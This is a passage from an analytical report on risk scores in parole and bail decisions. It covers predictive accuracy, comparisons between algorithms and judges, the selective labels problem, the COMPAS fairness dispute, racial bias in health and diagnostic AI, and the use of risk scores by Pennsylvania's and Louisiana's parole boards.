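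*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) examines new data from the same courts, covering 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The success rate fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on, roughly half the drop in the 2011 study. It fell both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and there was little sign that judges were aiming for a set session length. An independent team should check the result, because this is a discussion paper and two of its four authors worked on the 2011 study. Still, the result makes Chatziathanasiou's conclusion that there is no effect look too strong.

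He has a better point about how people use the study. When critics of AI in courts raise biased algorithms, defenders often cite the study of hungry judges. Even if the effect is real, it shows that judges are inconsistent, not how well they predict reoffending. It would also be a weak reason to buy software, since a court could require judges to take more breaks instead, as Meier and colleagues suggest.

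### What an AUC means for one prisoner

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi bring together three reviews of how well risk tools predict. The first covered six pretrial tools, including the commercial risk score COMPAS and the nine-factor Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The second covered nine sentencing tools, with AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people the range narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75, so the best and worst results came from small samples. The third, from 2012, combined 68 studies from 13 countries and found averages of 0.66 for general offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

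According to *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022), Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, counts an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 as good and 0.76 or above as excellent. These labels can mislead a board deciding on a single prisoner. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 prisoners would be rearrested after release, that scores form bell curves of the same width for those who would be rearrested and those who would not, and that the threshold makes sensitivity and specificity equal. The AUC then determines what share of the flagged prisoners would be rearrested.

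| AUC | Sensitivity and specificity | Rearrest rate among flagged prisoners | Rearrest rate among cleared prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 55% | 45% | 35% |
| 0.70 | 64% | 55% | 27% |
| 0.79 | 72% | 63% | 21% |

Without a risk score, each prisoner's estimated chance of rearrest is 40%, and a tool with an AUC of 0.57 barely changes that estimate. Among 1,000 prisoners, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 flags about 470, including about 210 who would not be rearrested, and misses about 140 who would be. A board that used this tool for all 1,000 decisions would do much better than one that drew lots. But the prediction for any one flagged prisoner would be right only about 55% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss.

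The LSI-R, one of the most widely used risk tools, dates from the 1990s. Machine learning has not clearly improved on older methods like it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this is because the inputs are simple. Age, criminal record, charges and employment fit in a short table, while complex models help most with text, images or sound.

The comparisons with human judges in the 2026 review used conventional scores or statistical models, so they don't show how well an LLM would do. An LLM might have an advantage because it can read a whole prison file or hearing transcript. But a fair test would need cases that were not in its training data, because an LLM could repeat outcomes from a public dataset it was trained on.

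### Four direct comparisons

A risk score can predict reoffending better than chance and still do worse than a judge, so answering the question requires a direct comparison. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) and Lin and colleagues (2020) ran experiments in which people and algorithms judged the same written cases. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared real bail rulings with those an algorithm would have made, and Laqueur and Copus did the same for parole.

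| Study | Humans | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid | Untrained people | Predict reoffending from a brief description | Both sides right in about 65% of cases |
| Lin and colleagues | Untrained people | The same, with more information on each case | Algorithms right in 90% of cases, people in 60% |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Bail judges | Choose whom to release before trial | Algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime |
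| Laqueur and Copus | New York parole board | Choose whom to parole | Board released 20%; algorithm could have released 49% to 80% without more arrests |

Keily reports the results of the two experiments in *Algorithms getting better at predicting parole outcomes*, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the bail results.

In Dressel and Farid's experiment, risk software predicted reoffending no better than strangers did, but the strangers learned after each guess whether they had been right, so they could improve as they went along. A parole board rarely gets such quick feedback, and it gets none about the prisoners it refuses. In experiments without immediate feedback, people did considerably worse.

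Lin and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment and got similar results. They then gave both the algorithms and the people more facts about each case, closer to what a court has, and only the algorithms improved. Overall accuracy can look high whenever reoffending is rare, and Keily does not give the reoffending rate for these cases, so it is unclear how much of the 90% accuracy reflects skill.

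Neither experiment tested judges or parole board members. The participants' task was also easier in one respect, because every fact they saw was relevant and in the same format, while a judge has to pick the useful facts out of police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner. But a judge might also learn something in the courtroom that no written summary contains. Only studies of real rulings can show which difference matters more, and those studies have a serious gap in their data.

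### What would the refused prisoners have done?

The gap is known as the selective labels problem. A "label" here is the outcome that an algorithm learns to predict, such as arrest within three years. It arises like this:

1. A board considers a group of prisoners and releases some of them.
2. Police records show which of the released prisoners were arrested again. For the refused prisoners there is no outcome to record.
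3. Researchers train an algorithm on the released prisoners, then use it to estimate the risk of the refused ones from recorded facts such as age and criminal history.
4. The estimates are right only if refused prisoners behave like released prisoners with the same recorded facts.
5. The board may have refused some of them because of something that is not in the data, such as a threat made at the hearing. If so, they could be more dangerous than they look on paper.

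A parole board might consider 100 men aged 45 with the same criminal record and release 60, of whom six (10%) are arrested. An algorithm trained on the released men would predict four arrests among the other 40. But if the board refused those 40 because they had made threats, their true rate might be 30%, or 12 arrests. The board would wrongly appear to have overlooked 40 safe men, because the algorithm's data did not include the threats.

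Ordinary validation studies of risk scores rarely discuss this kind of distortion. The experiments with written cases avoid the missing outcomes by using only people whose outcomes are known, so they cannot show how well either risk scores or humans would predict reoffending among the people whom courts keep locked up. Some studies fill in the missing outcomes by assumption. For example, one simulation of Virginia's sentencing tool assumed that prisoners would reoffend at the same rate as released people with the same score.

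A second difficulty is the omitted payoff problem. A board may consider a prisoner safe to release but refuse him parole because it thinks he deserves more time in prison. Anyone who treats that refusal as a prediction that he would reoffend will count it as a mistake.

#### Bail

Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the second difficulty by choosing bail, where the law in their setting told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. To deal with the missing outcomes, they relied on the random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges released some defendants like those the strict judges would have jailed. The researchers could check the algorithm's predictions against what happened after those releases. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about how much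 the judges had seen that was not in the data.

They found that judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed additional defendants from all levels of risk, rather than starting with the most dangerous. The current charge in particular seemed to mislead judges, who tended to release high-risk people facing a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

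Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what the defendants would do. Decisions based on this model's predictions reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did, probably because the model copied what judges usually do without their erratic departures from it. This fits Meehl's view that formulas outperform human judgment largely because they are consistent.

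Later work on bail is more mixed. Rambachan (2024), whom Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every decision to judges. Replacing all decisions was better only under some views of how to weigh jail against crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges with the PSA on cash bail decisions and found that the PSA made more errors and raised more false alarms. Researchers built Kleinberg's algorithm for their study, whereas courts use the PSA, so a court that buys a risk tool because of Kleinberg's result may get one that predicts no better than its judges.

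#### Parole in New York

Parole is harder to study because boards may consider more than risk. New York changed its law in 2011 to make the board concentrate on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, but the board could still consider other factors. Laqueur and Copus trained their algorithm on 4,168 men whom the board released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 facts about each. It predicted arrests within three years with an AUC of 0.79 for any arrest and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest.

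The researchers did not know which commissioners had heard each case, so they could not compare strict commissioners with lenient ones. They checked the missing outcomes in three other ways.

- **Second hearings.** If the board had seen something damning in the prisoners it refused, it should have gone on refusing them more often than their records would suggest. A model of the board's decisions gave these men a 20% chance of release, and the board released 24% of them at their next hearing.
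- **Prisoners who served their full sentence.** The board refused 6,784 men whom the prisons later released because their sentences had run out. The algorithm was accurate about arrests in general but too optimistic about violence. It predicted violent felony arrests for 9% of the men, and the real figure was 11.7%.
- **A more lenient year.** In 2017 the release rate rose to 31%, so the board must have released many men whom it would have refused before. The algorithm predicted that 15% would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the additional releases account for the whole difference, those men were about 50% riskier than predicted.

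So the board seemed to know something that the data did not contain, though not much. To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus repeated their calculations assuming that refused prisoners were up to twice as risky as predicted. Even then, the board could have raised its release rate from 20% to 49% without more arrests, while removing racial gaps in release rates. Or it could have released the same number of people and roughly halved the arrest rate, from 33% to 17%.

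Of the prisoners the board released, 31% were arrested within three years, and 6.9% were arrested for a violent felony. The researchers predict that if the board had released everyone, the rates would have been 35% and 8%. If they are right, refusing parole to some prisoners only slightly lowered the arrest rate among those released.

The second check, which is the most direct test, covers only men whose sentences ran out, however. It therefore leaves out people serving sentences with no end date, such as 15 years to life, and a board is likely to be most careful about them. The third check may include some of these people, but it follows them for only one year.

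It's also unclear whether the board was trying to predict arrests. About 1% of the men released after a conviction for second-degree murder were arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. The board's decisions suggest it was stricter with the murderers. It may have misjudged their risk, thought they deserved more punishment, or feared bad publicity if one of them killed again. Laqueur and Copus say they cannot distinguish poor prediction from retribution. Although their result is strong evidence that New York's decisions did not follow risk, it is weaker evidence that the commissioners could not judge it.

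#### When the decision changes the risk

The board's decision may change a prisoner's risk of reoffending, but all these comparisons treat that risk as fixed before the hearing. Meier and colleagues used prisoners' places in the queue to estimate the effect of release. If place in the queue affects release but is unrelated to prisoners' characteristics, any later difference between early and late cases should come from the release itself. They estimated that each percentage point added to the chance of parole lowers the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points.

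That estimate is probably too large. It implies that parole cuts the chance of return by 60 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on the queue, yet only about 50% of those who served their full term went back to prison. The prisoners whom the queue affected might have been unusually high-risk. It is still plausible that parole reduces returns to prison, and in New York an extra year in prison after the last hearing was associated with a slightly higher arrest rate. If longer imprisonment does increase reoffending, a board that refuses parole because of a high risk score may help cause the reoffending that the score predicted.

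### Rearrest is a poor stand-in for crime

These studies all use proxies for reoffending. Laqueur and Copus count arrests, Meier and colleagues count returns to prison, and the "crime" in Kleinberg's bail study is mostly failure to appear in court. Arrest records miss unreported and unsolved offences, and they include arrests of innocent people. The New York data cover only arrests in that state, so a man arrested in New Jersey would count as a success.

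These errors matter more because they are not random. Arrests depend on where the police are as well as on who commits crimes. Suppose that two men on parole carry drugs equally often, but police patrol only one man's street every night. That man is much more likely to be arrested. An algorithm that learns from arrest records will give people like him higher scores, and it will look accurate when researchers check those scores against later arrests.

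Measuring reoffending by arrests also biases the comparison against humans. An algorithm trained on arrests predicts the same outcome that researchers use to grade it. A board member who considers actual harm will score lower whenever arrests don't match harm.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a better outcome to measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing, though missing a court date is very different from what parole boards fear. Laqueur and Copus looked separately at violent felonies because police have less discretion over them than over drug possession, and arrests for violence match victims' reports better. Their algorithm was less accurate for violent felonies than for arrests of any kind, which depend more on police choices.

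## Can a score be fair to everyone it judges?

A risk score can rarely be fair in every sense at once. If one group has a higher rearrest rate than another, and a high score is equally reliable for both, the score will usually wrongly flag a larger share of the people in the first group who are not rearrested. This problem became widely known after a 2016 dispute over the COMPAS risk score in Broward County, Florida.

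### The COMPAS dispute

Broward County used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's investigation *Machine Bias* compared Brisha Borden, a young Black woman with a high-risk score, with Vernon Prater, a white man with a low-risk score. Borden faced no new charges, while Prater was later sentenced to eight years in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

Two cases prove very little, so the reporters also obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests over two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated anyone who scored 5 or more as flagged, a range the developer labels "medium" or "high". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts.

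| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Flagged, out of these | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| New arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| Not flagged, out of these | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All flagged defendants | 2,174 | 854 |
| New arrest, out of these | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the errors. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a flag meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest.

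Three years later, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data, described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The reporters required two years of records for people with no new arrest but not for people with one, so they included 998 too many people with a new arrest. Correcting this lowers the rearrest rate from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The share of flagged defendants with a new arrest falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. The 45% and 23% do not change, because they concern only people with no new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, while Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, because the gap between the shares of flagged defendants with a new arrest grows from four percentage points to six.

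### Why both sides could be right

The two sides were answering different questions. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate (FPR), the chance that he is flagged anyway, which equals one minus the specificity. A judge looking at a flagged defendant cares about the positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that the defendant will reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of true cases that the score misses, or one minus the sensitivity.

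Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation connects these measures, where $p$ is the group's base rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The equation comes from counting people. Correct flags make up $p \times (1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. There are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false flags for each correct one, so multiplying these two expressions gives the false flags as a share of the group. Dividing that by $1-p$, the share who are non-cases, gives the false positive rate.

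Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in the other. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40% in the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 17% in the second.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of the row above) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags, if 60% are correct | 500 | 300 |
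| False flags | 200 | 120 |
| No new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or about 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score flags the same share of people who are later arrested. Yet someone who is not later arrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. As long as the base rates differ and the other two measures stay equal, no change to the formula can remove this imbalance. Base rates differed in Broward County, so once flags were about equally reliable, some imbalance in the errors was inevitable.

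Better prediction would help, though. If the PPV rose to 0.9 and the FNR fell to 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10% and about 4%. Their ratio would stay the same, but far fewer harmless people in either group would be flagged. The conflict is this serious partly because risk scores are only moderately accurate.

### Someone has to choose

A designer who insists on equal false positive rates has to accept some other drawback, such as missing more of the true cases in the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County, if flags were equally reliable for both groups, lowering the Black false positive rate to match the white rate would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%.

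Another option is to set a higher threshold for Black defendants. A flag would then be stronger evidence against a Black defendant than against a white one. Chouldechova thinks giving up equal reliability may be the best choice in some cases. But separate thresholds would mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, and Laqueur and Copus note that New York's parole board cannot legally consider race.

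It's also not obvious that equal false positive rates are worth pursuing. Barenstein mentions that other researchers doubt the value of comparing them. One reason is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose police arrested another 500 harmless people from the first group in the example above, and none of them were flagged. The false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%, but the 200 people wrongly flagged would be no better off.

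Making a score equally reliable for every group also poses a problem, because it may require treating groups differently. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who read the rating the same way for everyone would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Ignoring race can cause a similar problem. Laqueur and Copus point out that if biased policing has inflated Black people's arrest records, a score that uses those records without correcting for the bias will overstate their risk.

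The threshold for flagging someone is also a value choice. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a score is calibrated, it makes sense to flag someone when the chance of an offence multiplied by the harm of a miss exceeds the chance of no offence multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. The threshold is then a risk of about 28% at a ratio of 2.6, and about 6% at a ratio of 15. A parole board that used the 6% threshold would release hardly anyone.

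Officials can make these choices without realising it. If a county buys a risk score and treats "medium" as a warning, it adopts the developer's view of how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one offender.

### When cost stood in for illness

Some unfairness has causes other than conflicting measures and is much easier to fix. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the extra help, and the rest of those above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor for consideration.

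At the score that automatically qualified patients for help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, so they got lower scores. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

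A score like this can be perfectly calibrated to predict cost and still badly misjudge patients' needs. Healthcare Dive quotes the researchers' remedy, which was to predict a measure of health instead, such as the number of active chronic conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients were sicker.

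Arrests could be as poor a proxy for crime as cost was for illness. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, every percentage in the COMPAS dispute may be misleading, including the base rates. The hospital researchers could compare the scores with diagnoses and blood tests, but nobody has an equivalent record of who committed unsolved crimes, so a parole board can't correct its score in the same way.

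### Unequal errors in diagnostic AI

Systems that diagnose disease also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes how Glocker and colleagues tested models that read chest X-rays. They set each model's threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%, then measured performance for each group as its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. Compared with the average across groups, performance was about 11% worse for Black patients in detecting fluid around the lungs and about 7% worse for women in deciding that an X-ray showed nothing wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that X-ray models also miss disease more often in Black, Hispanic and poorer patients.

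Removing race from the data would not solve this, because neural networks can infer a patient's self-reported race from medical images. A model may then use race as a shortcut if race was correlated with a disease in its training data. The shortcut can fail at another hospital where that correlation doesn't hold.

LLMs allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can change a patient's stated race or sex and nothing else. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* did this with 286 difficult cases and three models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each case appeared in eight versions, and the models gave 123,552 answers. Accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups in ten comparisons with basic prompts, and in none when the prompt told the models to reason step by step.

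This is weak evidence of a consistent bias against one group. Of the ten instances in which accuracy was significantly lower for one of four racial and ethnic groups, four involved Black patients, and an even split would give two or three. But it shows that a patient's stated race or sex can affect an LLM's diagnosis, and that a hospital can change the size of the effect by rewording its instructions.

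Poor equipment can matter more than any of these differences. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a program for diabetic eye disease whose sensitivity was 87% in validation but 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India. Its specificity in those clinics fell as low as 14%. These failures were partly due to the clinics' cameras, which took worse pictures. Buyers often can't anticipate such failures. In one review covering a decade, fewer than 30% of authorised devices came with information about the demographics of their training data.

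Base rates also differ between groups of patients, so Chouldechova's equation applies to diagnosis. The conflict is usually less contentious there, because patients in every group want the disease found if they have it, and a false alarm normally leads to another test. So a gap in sensitivity between groups is mostly a technical fault, which developers can reduce with better data and cameras. In parole, a false alarm can keep someone in prison for years, and no further test will reveal the error.

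### Judging one person by what others did

Even a score with equal error rates could keep someone in prison because of what other people with similar records did. A prisoner with a 60% risk score has not committed the predicted crime, and he may be among the 40% who never would. ProPublica reports that Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, feared that using risk scores in sentencing would undermine "individualized and equal justice".

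Human judgement generalises too. A board member who believes a prisoner's apology does so because similar apologies have seemed sincere before, and one who distrusts a man with no job to go to is thinking of other men without jobs. Neither can know what this prisoner will do. The research on judges' simple rules suggests they may also use fewer facts than the score does. If it is always wrong to hold someone because of what similar people did, boards should not consider risk at all.

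The reply is right about prediction but doesn't answer the whole objection. Like Catherine Taylor, whom a background check wrongly flagged, a prisoner may know something that a score with fixed inputs leaves out, and he needs a person he can tell. It also matters which facts put him in the group. Age had the strongest effect on COMPAS scores in ProPublica's analysis, and defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for criminal record and other factors. Age is a fact that a prisoner cannot change, and Louisiana has gone further in making release depend on facts of this kind.

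The objection is also stronger before trial than in parole. A defendant awaiting trial has not been convicted of the charge, so the forecast may be the main reason to detain him. A prisoner applying for parole is serving a sentence for a crime he was convicted of. Holding him until the sentence ends because of a group rate is easier to defend, provided he deserved the sentence. Few people object when a doctor orders a scan because of a patient's age, since the scan then examines that patient.

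### Racial gaps in human parole decisions

Parole boards also treat racial groups unequally. Laqueur and Copus found that white men in New York had a higher release rate than Black or Hispanic men in every year from 2012 to 2018. They cite a 2016 *New York Times* analysis of first hearings, in which the board released one in four white men but fewer than one in six Black and Hispanic men.

The gap has since grown, according to a report by researchers at New York University's law school, as described in the university's student newspaper, WSN. From 2022 to 2024, people of colour were on average about 32% less likely than white people to get parole, up from an earlier average of 18.8%. If the board had paroled people of colour at the same rate as white people, it would have released another 1,338 of them in those three years. The researchers blame vague legal language and the board's emphasis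 on the original crime.

These figures don't prove that commissioners discriminate. Prisoners of different races may differ in ways that properly affect release, and a statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Comparing rearrest rates after release doesn't show whether commissioners discriminate either, because even if a board applied the same risk limit to everyone, the people released from one group could have a higher average risk than those released from another.

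Still, Laqueur and Copus's simulation of release by predicted risk is good evidence that New York could reduce racial inequality in parole without making the public less safe. The simulation doesn't show that a score would be fair in ProPublica's sense, because racial groups can have equal release rates but unequal false positive rates.

A state that rejects a score because of its false positive rates should also ask what its parole board's rates are, though nobody can calculate those directly because of the selective labels problem. COMPAS looked worse than a human decision-maker partly because it recorded a score for every defendant, including those who went free, and reporters could check those scores.

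## What has happened where scores shape parole?

Pennsylvania's parole board saw a computer forecast for each prisoner but was free to ignore it, and the forecasts had little measurable effect on its decisions. Since August 2024, Louisiana has barred prisoners whose risk score is too high from going before its parole board. Paroles there fell by about four-fifths, though the score was only one of several causes.

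### Pennsylvania's forecasts

Pennsylvania developed its forecasts after a series of killings. In September 2008, after parolees had shot and killed two police officers, the governor ordered an independent review of the parole system. Within months, another parolee committed two more murders. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, then paid for the random forest described earlier. Berk helped develop the forecasts and studied their effect.

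Between July and December 2012, the data for some prisoners were not ready in time for their hearings, so the board decided without forecasts. The system produced them later. Berk thought that missing the deadline was close to a matter of chance, so his study compared these prisoners with those whose forecasts the board had seen. The two groups were similar in age, race and most other respects, but 54% of the prisoners whose forecasts the board had seen were in prison for a violent offence, compared with 34% of the others, because officials had dealt with violent offenders first.

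Among 14,283 prisoners having their first hearing, the board paroled 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one. This small difference may not be due to the forecasts. The board generally paroled 52% of violent offenders and 62% of the rest, so if one group had 20 percentage points more violent offenders, that alone would lower its parole rate by about two points.

Berk also compared prisoners who had the same forecast. These are the parole rates where the system rated its forecast as highly reliable.

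| Forecast | Non-violent offence, board did not see forecast | Non-violent offence, board saw forecast | Violent offence, board did not see forecast | Violent offence, board saw forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Arrest for a non-violent crime | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

Prisoners with good forecasts did better even when the board had not seen the forecasts. The board already had a risk questionnaire, a guideline score and each prisoner's disciplinary record, and the random forest that produced the forecasts used much of the same information. Berk concluded that the overall pattern of releases had not changed.

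The table does show a large drop in the parole rate for one group, prisoners whose offence was not violent but for whom the system forecast violence. Their rate was 54% when the board had not seen the forecast and 39% when it had. One would expect a forecast to matter most for this group, because the offence itself gives the board no warning. But Berk does not report how many prisoners each percentage is based on, so the drop could be partly due to chance.

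#### Did the board release different people?

The board could have paroled about the same number of people but chosen them differently. To test this, Berk trained a model on the decisions the board made with forecasts, then used it to predict what the board would have done with 5,153 prisoners whose forecasts came too late for the board to use. The model predicted that the board would have refused 17% of the people it had paroled and paroled 48% of those it had refused. Berk warned against taking these figures literally, but inferred that the forecasts might well have changed a substantial number of decisions.

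Even that inference looks too strong. Berk's models of the board got about 30% of its decisions wrong. The predicted reversals are about 29% of the cases, so the models' errors could account for all of them. The predictions also imply that the board would have paroled about 70% of these prisoners, but it paroled only 58% of those whose forecasts it saw.

#### Did arrests fall?

Berk used a different comparison for arrests. He took 10,381 people paroled after a first hearing between 2011 and 2013, and followed each for two years. He then fitted a trend over time and looked for a sudden change around the end of 2012, when forecasts became routine.

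He found that the odds of an arrest for a violent crime while on parole, relative to no arrest, fell to 0.66 times their previous level, which was about 0.05 just before the change. The odds for non-violent crimes fell to 0.81 times their previous level, which was about 0.48. Among 1,000 parolees, this means about 23 arrests for violent crimes instead of 33, and about 273 for non-violent crimes instead of 314.

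That is a large benefit from forecasts that barely changed whom the board released, and Berk admits readers might find it too good to be true. He notes that the arrest data cover a longer period, so board members may have learned to use the forecasts after the first six months. The discussions that came with the new system may also have led them to look more carefully at the information they already had.

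A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the forecasts from that of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as how closely officers supervised people on parole. Berk knew of no such change, and he got similar results with four different start dates for the forecasts. When he allowed the trend to curve, the estimates stayed about the same size but became far less certain. In the version he published in 2017, Berk concludes that machine learning forecasts can improve parole decisions. The evidence better supports his more modest conclusion that the forecasts did not make the public less safe.

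The forecasts might have had a larger effect if the board had relied on them. Berk projected that if the board had released only people who were forecast not to be arrested, about 27% of those released would have been arrested within two years, instead of 58%. But the board would then have released far fewer people, and Pennsylvania law required its members to use their own discretion.

### Louisiana's TIGER

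Louisiana's risk score is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University, and Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who taught there, created it with a $1.75 million federal grant. The grant was part of a 2014 initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Nordyke told ProPublica that the plan was to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them plenty of counselling, therapy and job training.

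According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), TIGER guided rehabilitation and, from 2018, parole decisions as well, and law students at the university cited low scores when they argued for a prisoner's release. One man left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of his score.

At that time the score seems mostly to have helped people get out. Louisiana's previous tool had 13 questions and rated most prisoners as medium risk, and Shihadeh said that almost nobody got parole as a result. He and Nordyke based TIGER on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 released prisoners, and it put most people towards the low-risk end. Nordyke said that nobody in the records who was released after a second-degree murder conviction had returned to prison, which fits the very low rate of violent arrests among released murderers in New York.

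LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the old tool. About 42% of Louisiana parolees returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would be right 58% of the time, barely worse than the old tool. TIGER would be a real improvement if the 80% refers to the same outcome, but LSU, which was promoting its own researchers' work, does not say what the figure measures.

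#### The 2024 law

Jeff Landry, a former police officer, called early release a slap in the face to crime victims and campaigned for governor on making it harder to get. In 2024, after he took office, the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August of that year. Under a second law, most people already in prison can now seek parole only if TIGER rates them as low-risk.

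About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although some of them would not have been eligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses a score to automatically rule out parole for so much of its prison population.

The factors that count towards the score include:

- the crimes a prisoner has committed
- his work history
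- his age at first arrest
- any marijuana convictions
- any earlier parole that the state revoked.

Nothing a prisoner does to rehabilitate himself in prison affects the score. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, objects in particular to the use of work history, because people from poor areas have had fewer chances to get a job. In her view, using work history to decide who can seek parole implies that the poor are less deserving of a chance at release than the rich.

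The law also made false alarms more harmful. When officials used TIGER to decide who needed help, someone it wrongly rated as a moderate risk might have to take an unnecessary class. The same mistake can now keep him in prison for years. A sensible cut-off for assigning classes may therefore be far too low for refusing parole.

#### Two men with the same rating

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, due in September 2024, prison officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible because his TIGER score classed him as a moderate risk. Earlier parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and decades ago Alexander had violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew.

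Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record when the board heard his case in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, and the state had revoked his parole twice. His prison's warden told the board that Allen had worked hard to overcome his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

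Allen's success does not show that his score was wrong. If 40% of people with a given rating reoffend, the other 60% don't, and a reporter looking for someone who stayed out of trouble will easily find one. The two cases are better evidence of a change in what information the board can consider. In 2021 it could consider the warden's account, but now it cannot hear anything similar about Alexander. He said officials told him that nothing he did could change his score.

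#### Why paroles fell

Louisiana paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023, but only six a month after the law took effect. The drop can't all be blamed on the score. The same law requires a unanimous vote for parole and makes prisoners keep a clean disciplinary record for more years. Landry also appointed five new members to the seven-member board.

Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, or about 16 a month. Even if all those prisoners would otherwise have won parole, that is well short of the fall of 26 paroles a month. But the score may also have excluded people who did not yet have a hearing date. The published figures don't show how much of the fall each change caused.

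Former board members also said that some of their colleagues had refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score even before the law, when the scores were only advisory. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board until 2024, cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished than about the score.

#### The case for a bar

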